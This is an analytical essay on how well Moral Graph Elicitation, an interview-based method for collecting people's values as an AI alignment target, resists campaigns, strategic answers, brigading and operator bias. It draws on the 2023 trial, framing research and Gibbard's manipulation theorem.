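# Manipulation resistance of values elicitation and moral graphs

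## What values elicitation does, and what would count as manipulating it

Values elicitation means asking people what matters to them and recording their answers in a form others can act on. It interests AI chatbot developers because users disagree on some of the questions they ask chatbots, and developers are uneasy about settling those questions by themselves. The established methods collect preferences, principles or votes rather than values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In constitutional AI, the developer writes a short list of principles. Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, opened that list to the public through Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's.

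Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) interviews participants instead of asking them to vote on statements. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed it in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI, originally calling it Democratic Fine-Tuning. A language model talks with each participant about what they care about, and participants then judge which of the collected values are wiser than others. The result is a moral graph, which the institute offers as an "alignment target", meaning data from which a developer can build a training objective. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method and lists robustness against manipulation among six properties that any such target needs.

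Moral graph elicitation (MGE) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that is more than a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want a place that is open and that allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value here, because it reflects something the person wants to honour. Much of MGE is designed to get from what people first say to criteria of this kind.

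### From a question to a moral graph

Whoever runs the process (the operator) first chooses scenarios, which are questions a chatbot might receive where the right response is contested. In one scenario from the 2023 trial, an imagined user writes that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Participants say what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, not whether the girl should have the abortion.

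The participant then chats with a language model, which was GPT-4 in the trial. People asked about their values tend to offer goals, rules or slogans, so the operator's prompt instructs the model to keep asking questions until it can name what the person pays attention to when choosing. It may ask about a similar choice, the good thing that a rule protects, a personal memory, or someone the participant admires. One participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. When the model asked for an experience of her own, she described a pregnancy scare in college, how frightened she had been, and how little she had thought about the full outcome. She added that she now looks to the Bible for guidance.

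The model uses such a chat to draft a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies, each of which names one thing the person attends to when choosing. A policy belongs on the card only if it matters to the person beyond its usefulness. This participant's card was titled "Religious Adherence", and its policies included actions that align with the user's religious beliefs and the consequences of not adhering to them. Participants can ask for changes. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a faith she considers false, and eventually accepted the card for fellow Christians only.

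Many participants describe much the same value, so the software merges cards. It compares a new card's attentional policies with those of cards already in the pool, and a prompted model decides whether any existing card expresses the same value. The written criterion is strict, because people following either card would have to pay attention to exactly the same things, and each card's author would have to feel that the other card fully captured what they care about. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card, called the canonical card, and says how well it fits. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool as a canonical card.

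The process has now produced a set of cards but no way to choose between them. GPT-4 then groups cards that could be more and less wise versions of each other and writes transition stories, which are short accounts of an invented person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. The model first states what both values were really about, then what the person realized about the old one, then how the old attentional policies look in light of the new ones. In the abortion case, such a story might follow someone who once answered the girl in the spirit of "Religious Adherence" and now favors "Faith-anchored personal growth", a card that directs attention to her own relationship with her faith and to her conscience.

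Participants read three of these stories and vote on whether the person in each became wiser. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what was important in the old one or balances it against something else that matters. The context is a short phrase that a language model extracts from the scenario, such as "when advising someone in distress".

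If enough participants agree, the pair becomes an edge, a one-way link from the less wise card to the wiser one in that context. Klingefjord and colleagues require a majority. The first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), describes two further filters. The team discarded an edge if a substantial minority thought the move ran the other way, or if the answers were scattered too widely over the options. Where people disagree about the direction, the graph has no link, and a model trained on it would have to use its own discretion.

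Finally, the operator ranks the cards within each context by PageRank, a method devised for web pages. A card scores highly when high-scoring cards point to it. A developer could then look up the top card for a conversation's current context and train a model to answer according to it.

### The 2023 trial

The evidence about MGE comes almost entirely from one run. The institute used Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, to recruit about 500 Americans who matched the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose among three scenarios: the abortion question, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons that the rioters of 6 January used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% of participants got as far as a values card. The run produced a graph of 85 canonical cards and 100 edges.

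With three stories each, the 500 participants cast at most 1,500 wisdom votes, an average of 15 for each of the 100 edges. The actual average was lower because some votes went to pairs that never became edges. In the October report, 71 possible edges had enough votes to consider, and the team dropped two of them because people disagreed on the direction.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies on Polis, each with an equivalent sample of 300 participants. One repeated Anthropic's exercise, with its first 25 seed statements and its general invitation to help pick rules for a chatbot. The other asked participants the abortion question and used 25 opening messages from the MGE chats as seeds. The researchers used both studies to compare how legitimate people found the process, including whether they trusted it and felt it had captured what they cared about. MGE scored higher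 on every question the researchers reported. Neither study measured how easily someone could sway the outcome, so the trial doesn't show whether interviews or votes are easier to manipulate.

The study also had no stakes, since no chatbot changed its behaviour because of the graph. The team conceded in the October report that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked. Participants who knew that their answers would settle how ChatGPT speaks to pregnant teenagers would also have had a reason to distort them. These participants had little reason to, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how people would act in a contested public process.

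### Four threats

The result of values elicitation should change when people's values change, so influencing the result is not in itself manipulation. Klingefjord and colleagues call a target robust if a resourceful third party would find it hard to push it towards "an arbitrary set of values". The qualifier "arbitrary" matters because some influence is legitimate. If a preacher's sermons lead a woman to live differently, and she later gives the interviewer different answers, the preacher has changed the input without corrupting it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because the operator sees only the interview.

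MGE's designers were mainly concerned about sincere people who repeat slogans. Someone who types "abortion is murder" or "her body, her choice" usually means it. Any manipulation happened earlier, in a campaign or on social media, where the same effort reached thousands of people. A vote on statements records the slogan directly. Edelman and colleagues add that a slogan can signal membership in a group or stand for a worked-out position on an issue such as community safety, and that a system that stores only the text cannot tell which.

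A participant answers strategically when they knowingly give an answer they do not believe because it improves the result for them. An opponent of abortion might guess that "Religious Adherence" will do badly and describe a gentler value that would steer the girl to the same decision. Or she might vote against every story in which someone moves away from her side's card. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design post the Meaning Alignment Institute published in August 2023, predicted that on questions of hard power, where one group's gain is another's loss, users would try to find values that would "win" and would claim that their own group's value was more comprehensive.

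The researchers proposed using cycles to detect manipulation. If group A votes that its value is wiser than group B's, and group B votes the reverse, the links form a cycle, and the operator can remove them and send the dispute to some other procedure. The trial produced one small cycle, which the researchers left out of the ranking. But a cycle forms only when two sides vote in opposite directions. If only one side votes strategically while everyone else answers in good faith, the votes may produce an ordinary edge instead.

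Organised pressure takes two forms, which require very different resources. In brigading, many real people join the process together to push an agreed result. At 15 minutes each, fifty recruits, a tenth of the trial's sample, would have spent about twelve and a half hours in total. In a Sybil attack, one actor takes part under many fake identities, and the resources needed depend on how hard it is to obtain an account and sustain a believable interview. Brigading is hard for any theory of manipulation to handle because it need not involve any false statements. If a church asks its members to take part and each gives an honest interview, the distortion comes entirely from who took part.

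In the trial, campaigns could not send their supporters because the researchers paid for a fixed number of participants with a fixed make-up. This protection came from the sample, not the interview, and would not carry over to the process the institute hopes for. In the August post, the authors imagined participation as widespread as voting, potentially with billions of people. Brigades and fake accounts could exploit such open participation.

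The last threat comes from the operator and its model. The operator picks the scenarios, the model, the prompts and the thresholds. The model conducts the interview, drafts the card, decides which cards are the same and writes the stories on which people vote. The August post, under the heading "Leading the Witness", raised the concern that the chatbot might give people cards that misstate their position, or even plant values that suit whoever runs the system. Klingefjord and colleagues also list model bias as a limitation, because they do not know how far a convincing story can sway a participant. An operator who wanted a particular result would only need to change a prompt, not recruit a crowd or create fake accounts. In the October report, the institute answered that outsiders could audit how chats became cards, and that a company would find it harder to alter the graph in secret because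 anyone can read it. That would help against crude tampering, but only if the operator publishes the chats and prompts and somebody checks them. A slight bias in how the model phrases its questions would be much harder to spot in a transcript.

### Two versions of the claim

The claim that MGE resists manipulation has a broad form and a narrow one, and readers who see only the broad form will expect too much. The broad form dates from the October report, which predicts that marketing campaigns will seldom affect the graph, whether they promote a slogan, an ideal or a change in social norms. The reason it gives is that the chatbot keeps asking users what they care about underneath. The team had neither run a campaign against the process nor tested participants who had been exposed to one.

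In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues set a higher standard for robustness but limited their claims to part of it. Their opening discussion covers hackers, tyrants who persuade or threaten, plutocrats who pay for changes, and ideological warfare between factions. They then address only the last of these, which they describe as persuasion, factionalism and ideological battles, and leave hacking and sophisticated bad actors to later work. In a footnote, they narrow this further to robustness against well-meaning ideological people, such as someone who defers to a slogan on an issue they have not thought much about. Malicious ideological actors, they write, "will require other measures". A second footnote repeats this condition beside the results.

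The evidence concerns sincere individuals, although the definition of manipulation is about a resourceful third party. The main test compares how ideological a participant's first message looked with how well that participant thought the finished values represented them. It can support a claim about slogans from sincere people, but not about bribed or fake participants or coordinated groups.

They expect more because they think a person learns what to attend to under a value only by living by it, so a card is harder to invent than a slogan is to repeat. They claim only that such values are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate". Yet they hold rival methods to the wider standard, faulting reinforcement learning from human feedback because a rich outsider could bribe the workers who compare answers. MGE's participants in 2023 were also paid workers, recruited online, and nothing in the design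 would have stopped the same outsider from bribing them. However, a bribed MGE participant must get through an interview, and one vote on a story affects only one possible edge. That may well make the attack more expensive, though nobody has measured by how much.

Later accounts tend to leave out the caveats. Edelman and colleagues (2025) describe the values that MGE produces as non-ideological and cite the 2024 work as the demonstration. They list capture by political slogans as a typical outcome of methods that store values as plain text. In the same comparison, though, they call their own family of approaches "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

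### Runs since 2023

In October 2023 the institute planned a global run with human participants that would use 100 scenarios instead of three, and estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph.

The work that followed relied on synthetic data. In *Wise AI*, a grant page, Klingefjord proposed to generate data according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's theory of moral learning, fine-tune an open model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the outcome. His closing note on the page gives no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter. The institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, shows a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and the democratic uses with real groups, including a graph for San Francisco's housing disputes,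 as not yet funded.

In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model derived from Meta's Llama 3.1. The institute collected and generated user questions, used a chain of prompts to identify which attentional policies applied to each, and trained the model on the resulting conversations. It did not publish a paper with the model. A dataset made this way has no participants to brigade or impersonate, but the operator and the model answering the prompts make every choice, and the 2023 trial did not measure the influence of either.

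No larger run with human participants appears to have followed, nor any replication by another group. The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts, which extends into 2026, includes later work on the character of AI models, markets after advanced AI and the alignment of institutions, but no second trial of MGE. The method's whole empirical base therefore remains 85 cards from 500 Americans, although its developers wondered how it would fare in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates.

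The closest independent evidence is on a related question, whether a language model can infer a person's values from conversation. *AI and My Values* (2026) had a model infer participants' scores on a standard psychological values survey from their casual chats. The inferred scores agreed moderately with the participants' own survey scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. When participants compared charts of the two sets of scores without knowing which was which, 75% thought the survey's chart represented them better. The model did well on items that the survey worded ambiguously but badly on values that had never come up in the chat. That weakness would matter for MGE too, because the whole process takes the median participant 15 minutes.

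## How the interview is meant to filter out slogans

Klingefjord and colleagues gave the chatbot four kinds of question to get past slogans. The later kinds are for people who have trouble with the earlier ones.

### Four ways past a slogan

The chatbot usually starts by asking about similar choices the participant has made. If a participant says that an AI should be honest, it asks what they pay attention to when they are being honest. People who agree on the word may give different answers, and Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with three cards that could all be called honesty. One is about attending to doubts about a claim, given the limits of the methods behind it. Another is about precise wording, so that the listener can respond to what the speaker meant. The third is about bodily sensations that indicate whether a person fully stands behind what they are saying.

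If the participant answers with another slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good the rule protects and what the participant looks at when deciding that the rule is right. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives the example of someone who thinks the pregnant girl should talk to her local religious leader. That person may believe she needs wise people in her life who can advise her. Someone who says "her body, her choice" may think that people have to live with the decisions they make. The two positions belong to opposing camps, but many people would accept both reasons.

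If a participant can't say what the good thing is, the chatbot asks about a time when they lived by the value, or by something like it, and what they paid attention to then. If they can't think of one, it asks about someone they admire for embodying the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

These questions should distinguish people who would vote the same way for different reasons. Klingefjord and colleagues imagine someone who thinks that organisations should be flat, either because she wants to hear out people with little power or because she believes that large hierarchies waste effort. If a campaign for flat organisations won over one person of each kind, a poll would record two votes for the same statement, while two good interviews would produce two different cards, neither of which mentions flat organisations.

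People also adopt positions for reasons unrelated to the issue, such as peer pressure or the pleasure of a shared cause, and the chatbot may then find no value behind the position. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges in a footnote that a rule does not always have a value beneath it, and says that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the participant. This is desirable as a defence against campaigns, because it replaces the slogan with something the person does care about. However, the card may have little to do with the participant's original answer, and the replacement depends partly on the interviewer's questions.

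### The check for usefulness

The chatbot has instructions to weed out criteria that are merely useful before the software drafts a card. In the trial's parenting scenario, a father might pay attention to whether his son will pass the school year and whether the boy's eyes light up at anything. Passing the year matters mostly for what it leads to, so the chatbot should drop it. The trial produced a card called "Igniting Curiosity", which lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest.

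The check should filter out a good deal of campaign messaging, because many campaigns make claims about consequences, such as that a bypass will bring jobs or a curfew will cut burglaries. A participant who has accepted such a claim would be giving the chatbot a means to an end, and the chatbot should ask what the end is.

Campaigns about what is admirable would get past the check more easily. An advertisement that praises self-reliance or loyalty to one's church promotes something people want to honour, and a participant who has taken it to heart would pass the check sincerely. The institute's prediction about marketing campaigns also covers these messages, which seem to be the ones the check is worst at catching. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction between what matters in itself and what is merely useful is "a bit vague", and they leave its defence to others.

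### Knowing a value by living it

Klingefjord and colleagues think people mostly can't answer the questions by repeating more of the campaign. Their argument draws on research that treats a choice as a series of smaller decisions, each of which keeps or drops an option according to some criterion. What a person notices while choosing therefore reveals their criteria, and the researchers call this sequence a path of attention. People become familiar with the path by repeatedly choosing in that way. A rousing speech can convince someone in an afternoon without giving them any experience of acting on that conviction.

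The argument is persuasive for some values. A nurse who often breaks bad news could probably list things that no leaflet mentions, such as whether the patient has sat down yet or whether a relative is about to answer for him. Someone who had only read that medicine should be "patient-centred" would have little to add to the phrase. If a campaign had recently converted that person, they would have to answer the chatbot's questions from what they knew before the campaign.

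But participants can get around the need for experience in several ways, some of which the method itself provides. One question asks how a role model would choose, and a participant can draw the answer from a biography, a sermon or a campaign video. The model also drafts the card, so the participant only has to recognise it as their own, which is easier than writing it. Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants could endorse and evaluate moral reasoning they had not lived through. They saw this as an advantage when people vote on stories, but it also means that people could approve cards for values they have not lived by.

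Even a true story may not show a person living by the value on the card. For example, the "Religious Adherence" participant told the chatbot that she would have had an abortion at the time of her pregnancy scare.

The trial's data could be used to test the argument that a person can describe a path of attention only after following it. The researchers used a prompt to search the chats for participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one, and found 60 such conversations, which led to 20 distinct values. If the argument is right, cards from these participants should be more specific than cards from people who never faced the decision, and readers who did not know which was which should be able to tell them apart at better than chance. The researchers used the 60 conversations for another purpose and did not report this comparison.

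### The ideology test

In the test they did run, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model score participants' opening messages from 1 to 5 for how ideologically motivated they were. The prompt listed three signs of an ideological message: it echoes political slogans and ignores the specifics of the question, it passes strong judgement on how other people live, or it tries to persuade the reader. The researchers then sorted the messages into not ideological, slightly ideological and very ideological, and compared the groups' answers to a survey question asked afterwards: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?"

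The three groups gave similar answers. The researchers report no correlation between how ideological a first message looked and how well its writer felt represented, but they don't give a coefficient or the size of each group in the text.

Committed participants apparently did not see the interview as dishonest or as an attempt to convert them to another cause, which is a reasonable worry about a process that takes away people's slogans. Even the "Religious Adherence" participant, who had written the message that the prompt scored as most ideological on the abortion question, accepted her card. The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that people thought the cards represented what they care about even better than their own first answers did. This matters for any process meant to run more than once, because participants who felt cheated would be unlikely to come back.

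The test is much weaker evidence that the interview filters out slogans, because a failed filter would produce the same result. If the chatbot had only copied each participant's slogan onto the card in politer language, ideological participants would have been just as satisfied, perhaps more so. To tell whether the filter worked, the researchers would have had to look at the cards as well as the opening messages. Scoring the cards with the same prompt would not be enough, because the model writes every card as a calm list of things to attend to, and such a list will look unideological whatever the participant said.

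There was also little variation to explain. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, so about 55 of the 500 did not. Because those 55 were spread over three groups, only a large difference between the groups would have been visible.

The opening message is also an imperfect sign of outside influence. The prompt picks up preaching, but many people preach about convictions they have held and examined for decades, and someone who took a position from an advertisement last week may state it mildly. The test could not measure where a view came from, because the researchers did not expose anyone to a campaign. They did not put the Polis votes under pressure either. Klingefjord and colleagues count the later wisdom votes as a second buffer against rhetoric, but those also took place without a campaign.

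### Does talking undo a frame?

Political scientists have deliberately exposed people to campaign messages, and much of that work concerns framing. A framing effect occurs when the way a speaker presents an issue changes people's opinions by changing which considerations they have in mind. For example, a speaker can present protecting rainforests as a matter of indigenous rights or of the environment, and limits on urban growth as a way to save green space or to attract money.

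Frames are harder for MGE to filter out than slogans. If someone repeats a slogan's verdict, the chatbot can ask what lies behind it. But a frame gives people something to pay attention to, which is also what a values card lists. Someone who has spent a month hearing that abortion is about whether frightened girls have an older woman to turn to might well tell the chatbot, sincerely, that she looks for whether the girl has an older woman to turn to. The chatbot would have no reason to press her further, because this is the kind of answer it is designed to elicit.

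The interview might still help if discussing an issue weakens frames in general. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested this with conversations among citizens who had already seen a frame from political elites. Conversations with only common perspectives did not change the frame's influence, but conversations that included conflicting perspectives eliminated it.

An MGE interview looks more like the conversations that had no effect. The chatbot asks participants several times what they really care about and summarises their answers, but it isn't supposed to argue the other side.

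Defenders of MGE can fairly reply that the conflicting perspective need not come from another person. A participant who has adopted a frame about guidance from elders may remember a decision that her own elders made worse, and so supply the counterargument herself. The chatbot's requests for similar choices and personal memories should bring up such cases more often than a yes-or-no vote does. This is plausible, but Druckman and Nelson did not test it, and a participant whose memories all happen to suit the frame would get no correction. Participants also see other people's values in the transition stories, but only after their own card is finished.

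Defenders could also argue that the danger is smaller than laboratory experiments suggest. Chong and Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), argue that earlier experiments exaggerated the importance of framing because they mostly showed people a single frame, on one side of an issue, and compared them with people who saw none. In real politics both sides usually campaign. This is a good reason to worry less about campaigns on abortion, where Americans have heard both sides many times. It is less reassuring when only one group cares enough about a question to advertise, which may often be the case for questions about how a chatbot should behave. The argument also applies to votes as much as to interviews, so it gives no reason to prefer the interview.

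### Reasons that come afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements come mostly from quick intuitions, which people then look for reasons to support. If he is right, a participant who explains what she attends to may be building a plausible account during the chat instead of reporting how she chooses. Drawing on Haidt, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) suggest in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* that even the rare interviewee who states a policy for a particular trade-off is often rationalising, and that the policy need not predict what the person does.

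Invented reasons can make the interview easier to manipulate. A person who needs a reason quickly is likely to pick a familiar one, and a well-funded campaign works hard to make its reasons familiar. The interview could then do the opposite of what its designers intend and record the campaign's reasons as the person's own values, whereas a vote would record only that she agrees with the campaign.

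The best defence is that MGE does not need an accurate account of what causes people's choices. The operator wants to know how an AI should behave, and people can sensibly want it to follow criteria that they often fail to follow themselves. A father who shouts at his son may still be right that patience is better. On this view the card records an ideal, and the participant's approval of it matters, wherever the words came from. In the trial, 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking, which fits the idea that they were working out what they care about during it.

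That reply defends the cards but gives up the argument about lived experience. If a card may describe an ideal that the participant put into words ten minutes ago, it is no longer clear why a campaign could not supply it. Defenders could try to keep both claims by pointing out that the chatbot asks about particular occasions, and that memories of a real event limit what a person can plausibly say about it. The 2023 trial did not test how strong this limit is.

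### What an hour of questions revealed

Su and colleagues tested whether a model can predict a person's choices from an interview about their life. Forty-six adults typed answers to a language model for about an hour. It asked ten main questions on set themes, such as fears, coping with stress and the meaning of one's life, and three to five follow-ups based on what the person had written. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, each of which set one value or obligation against another. GPT-5 tried to predict each person's choices from the transcript.

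The model's predictions scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% without any information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have scored 40.7%. The sample was small, but the margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

Tailored follow-up questions, which MGE also relies on, did not help. The second group of 26 participants also answered four fixed questions, one of which asked for a rule the person usually follows and a time they broke it. Predictions from the transcripts scored 40.2% with the tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones.

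Su and colleagues then had a second language model read the transcripts to see where the predictions went wrong. In 85% of the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, it found nothing in the transcript that would distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives. People had talked about their values, fears and ways of coping, and most of this was relevant to the dilemmas but didn't settle them. In a separate reading, without seeing the answers or predictions, the model found an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma in only 9 of 782 cases. Where it did find something relevant, the option the transcript favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer among the other participants matched it 48% of the time. No human checked these labels, although a model from another company reached similar conclusions from the same transcripts.

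The interviews did reveal something about personality. With the tailored follow-ups, the model included the person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular personality label, among its two guesses 54% of the time, up from 33% without them. Su and colleagues conclude that interviews of this kind reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. The worry for MGE is that a values card might also be a self-description, which can be sincere and still reveal little about how the person chooses. A self-description is also easier to copy from a campaign than a habit is.

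Defenders of MGE can point out that Su and colleagues asked about life in general and then tested people on dilemmas the interviewer had never mentioned, whereas MGE's chatbot starts from the question that the card will help to answer. Su and colleagues even recommend something like MGE's approach, with short questions that mirror the structure of the decisions to come and ask what people did in the past instead of what their ideals are. Their own fixed questions went some way in this direction without improving the predictions, so they think such questions must come closer still to the decisions that matter. MGE's questions are closer in subject, but they begin with what ChatGPT should consider, which invites people to state an ideal.

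The participants were also hard to predict because their own choices were inconsistent. Five pairs of dilemmas posed the same trade-off in two different guises, and people took the same side both times in only about 33% of cases. An interviewer can't elicit a stable policy from someone who doesn't have one, so the interview isn't to blame for this. The inconsistency is still a problem for values cards, which assume that a person chooses by roughly the same criteria whenever the context is the same. Klingefjord and colleagues could answer that a new guise is a new context with its own values. But if contexts are that narrow, an operator would learn little about the next scenario from an interview about this one.

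### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies showed the same campaign to both interviewees and voters, which is needed to test the claim about MGE. A simple experiment would take one scenario and randomly assign participants to see either a campaign message or something neutral, then assign half of each group to the MGE interview and half to a vote on statements. The 2023 team already had most of the parts, because one of its Polis studies used the abortion question from the interviews, but it lacked the campaign message and random assignment.

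Measuring votes and cards on the same scale is difficult. Comparing the whole spread of cards between groups would not work well because there are so many cards. Suppose 250 people saw the message, 250 did not, and their interviews led to 28 equally common cards, about a third of the trial's 85. Even if the message had no effect, chance alone would make the two groups differ so much that about 19% of one group would have to switch cards to match the other.

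It would be better to decide in advance what the campaign is trying to achieve. If the message urged that the girl should turn to her elders, the voters could vote on a statement that ChatGPT should encourage this. For the interviews, raters who did not know who had seen the message would count the cards that list guidance from elders among their attentional policies. Let V₁ and V₀ be the shares of voters who approve the statement with and without the message, and C₁ and C₀ the shares of cards that contain the policy with and without it. The claim that interviews resist campaigns better than votes do then becomes a claim about one number:

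D = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

If D is positive, the campaign moved the votes further than it moved the cards. When all the shares are near one half and each of the four groups has n people, the standard error of D is about 1/√n. An 80% chance of detecting a D of ten percentage points at the usual 5% significance level would require about 784 people in each group, or a little over 3,100 in all. This is about six times the size of the 2023 trial, though only half of the participants would need interviews.

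The choice of message would matter a great deal. The designers' argument is strongest against a bare slogan and weakest against a moving personal story, which shows people what to attend to and gives them someone to admire. A fair trial would test both kinds of message and, to meet Chong and Druckman's objection, include a group that heard from both sides. *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions* set a precedent by analysing whole conversations in a framing experiment, with 235 American citizens in 50 groups, some like-minded and some mixed. Researchers could likewise search MGE transcripts for the point at which the campaign's language disappears, if it does.

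A shift in the cards would not by itself prove manipulation, since a good argument should change some minds. The researchers could return to the participants a few weeks later, show them the opposing case and ask whether they still endorsed their cards. If many of those who had seen the message rejected the policy it promoted, while people who had reached the same policy without the message kept it, the campaign would have put a policy on its targets' cards that they did not want there.

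## Strategic answers from real participants

A campaign can change a values card only by changing what a participant sincerely says, but a participant who has kept her own view can also distort the result by giving an answer she does not believe. Voting theorists call this manipulation, a technical term that *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses for strategically misreporting one's preferences. In an election, a voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by backing the more tolerable of the two front-runners. MGE asks participants what they pay attention to and whether an invented person became wiser, never which value they would like to win. Even so, a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 shows that no such procedure can guarantee that participants have no reason to misreport.

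### Gibbard's theorem

If a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and no single person can dictate the result, then in some situations somebody's best answer depends on what other people answer. This holds whether people rank candidates, score them out of ten or talk to a chatbot about their lives.

Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the proof, gives the exact definitions. A game form has a set of possible outcomes, a number of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function that takes every combination of strategies to one outcome. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do whenever the player has a choice. It is dominant for a player with given preferences if, whatever the others do, it serves those preferences at least as well as any other strategy would. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every preference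 order they might hold. A dictator is a player who can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do. The theorem is then:

If a game form is straightforward and has at least three possible outcomes, it has a dictator.

The proof starts by assuming that a procedure is straightforward, so every player has a dominant strategy for every preference order. Playing those strategies on the players' behalf turns the procedure into a ranked-ballot vote, in which players only submit their preferences. For each pair of outcomes, Gibbard asked which would win if everyone moved that pair to the top of their ranking, and he used the answers to build a group ranking. This ranking meets every condition of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem except the ban on a dictator. Arrow had proved that no method of ranking three or more options can meet all the conditions, so the group ranking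 must have a dictator, who also dictates the original procedure.

Vlek notes that a game form does not specify which strategy is honest. Talking about lying therefore requires a rule that picks out each person's honest answer. But if someone has no dominant strategy, her honest answer is not always her best one, whatever the rule.

The 1973 theorem covers procedures that don't involve chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended it to schemes in which ranked ballots determine only the probability of each option. Such a scheme gives nobody a reason to misreport only if it is a lottery over rules that each either give one voter all the influence or restrict the result to a fixed pair of options. One example is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Another is to draw two options at random and use the ballots to decide between them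 by majority. Gibbard called these examples unattractive. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) proved a similar result for answers of any form, provided that there are finitely many players, options and strategies.

### How well MGE fits the theorem

If the outcome is the top-ranked card in a context, MGE meets the conditions fairly well. A participant's strategy is her plan for replying to the chatbot and voting on the stories she sees. The chat has a limited length, so the number of plans is finite, though enormous. No participant can put any card she likes at the top regardless of what the others do. The language model's wording can vary between runs, so the 1978 result is the relevant one. This randomness doesn't prevent manipulation, because it is very different from picking one participant's card at random. Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation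 of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, showed that a mechanism that combines voting with only a little chance and respects unanimous wishes is still either manipulable or dictatorial.

The theorem fits less closely in other respects. It doesn't cover contexts where only two cards could come top. The developer might also use more than the top card, since Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that one could train a model on the order of all the values in a context. Participants would then care about several places in the ranking, and theorists know less about elections with several winners. *Manipulability of Consular Election Rules* (Ianovski and Wilson, 2016) shows that a strategy-proof rule for electing two winners must have a dictator unless it amounts to two separate single-winner elections. Ianovski and Wilson suspect that something similar holds for larger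 committees but met many obstacles to proving it. Treating the whole graph as the outcome avoids this difficulty, since Gibbard's theorem allows any kind of outcome.

The theorem also assumes that people might hold any preferences over the outcomes. Participants who all wanted the wisest value to win, whichever it was, would have much less reason to answer strategically. MGE's designers can reasonably hope that the interview encourages this attitude, but the procedure does not exclude people who already have a favourite.

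Klingefjord and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the extra information in a moral graph might overcome some impasses of social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual wishes. They quote the economist Amartya Sen, who took Arrow's theorem as a reason to collect more information than people's preferences. More information may well help an operator combine sincere answers sensibly, but it does not solve the problem of insincere ones. Gibbard placed no limit on how much information an answer could contain, so in his terms a fifteen-minute interview only gives each player a larger set of strategies.

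### One decisive vote

In the abortion scenario, a participant might believe that someone who moves from "Religious Adherence" (card X) to "Faith-anchored personal growth" (card Y) becomes wiser. But she might also want ChatGPT to steer the girl away from an abortion, and expect X to do this more reliably. If she and fourteen other people judge a story about the move, and the others split seven to seven, her answer decides whether a link from X to Y forms. The link forms if she says yes, as she believes, because eight of fifteen then agree, but she can prevent it by saying no.

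Suppose the only other link in the context runs from a fourth card to X. PageRank then ranks Y first if the link from X to Y forms, because Y inherits much of X's score, and X first if it does not. Her lie gets her the result she wants by changing whether that link forms.

We can add a third card, Z, "Informed Autonomy", which she likes least. If two other cards point to Z and one points to Y, X can no longer win, and her lie would put Z in first place.

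| Other links in the context | Her answer | Agree that X → Y is wiser | Link forms? | Top card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to X | Yes (honest) | 8 of 15 | Yes | Y |
| One to X | No | 7 of 15 | No | X |
| One to X, one to Y, two to Z | Yes (honest) | 8 of 15 | Yes | Y |
| One to X, one to Y, two to Z | No | 7 of 15 | No | Z |

The winners in the table are based on PageRank's usual setting, in which a card passes on 85% of its score. The same false answer gives the participant the best result in one graph and the worst in the other, so her best answer depends on how other people have voted. The random-pair scheme avoids this because the draw has already excluded every other option, whereas in MGE a vote about X and Y can decide whether Z comes top.

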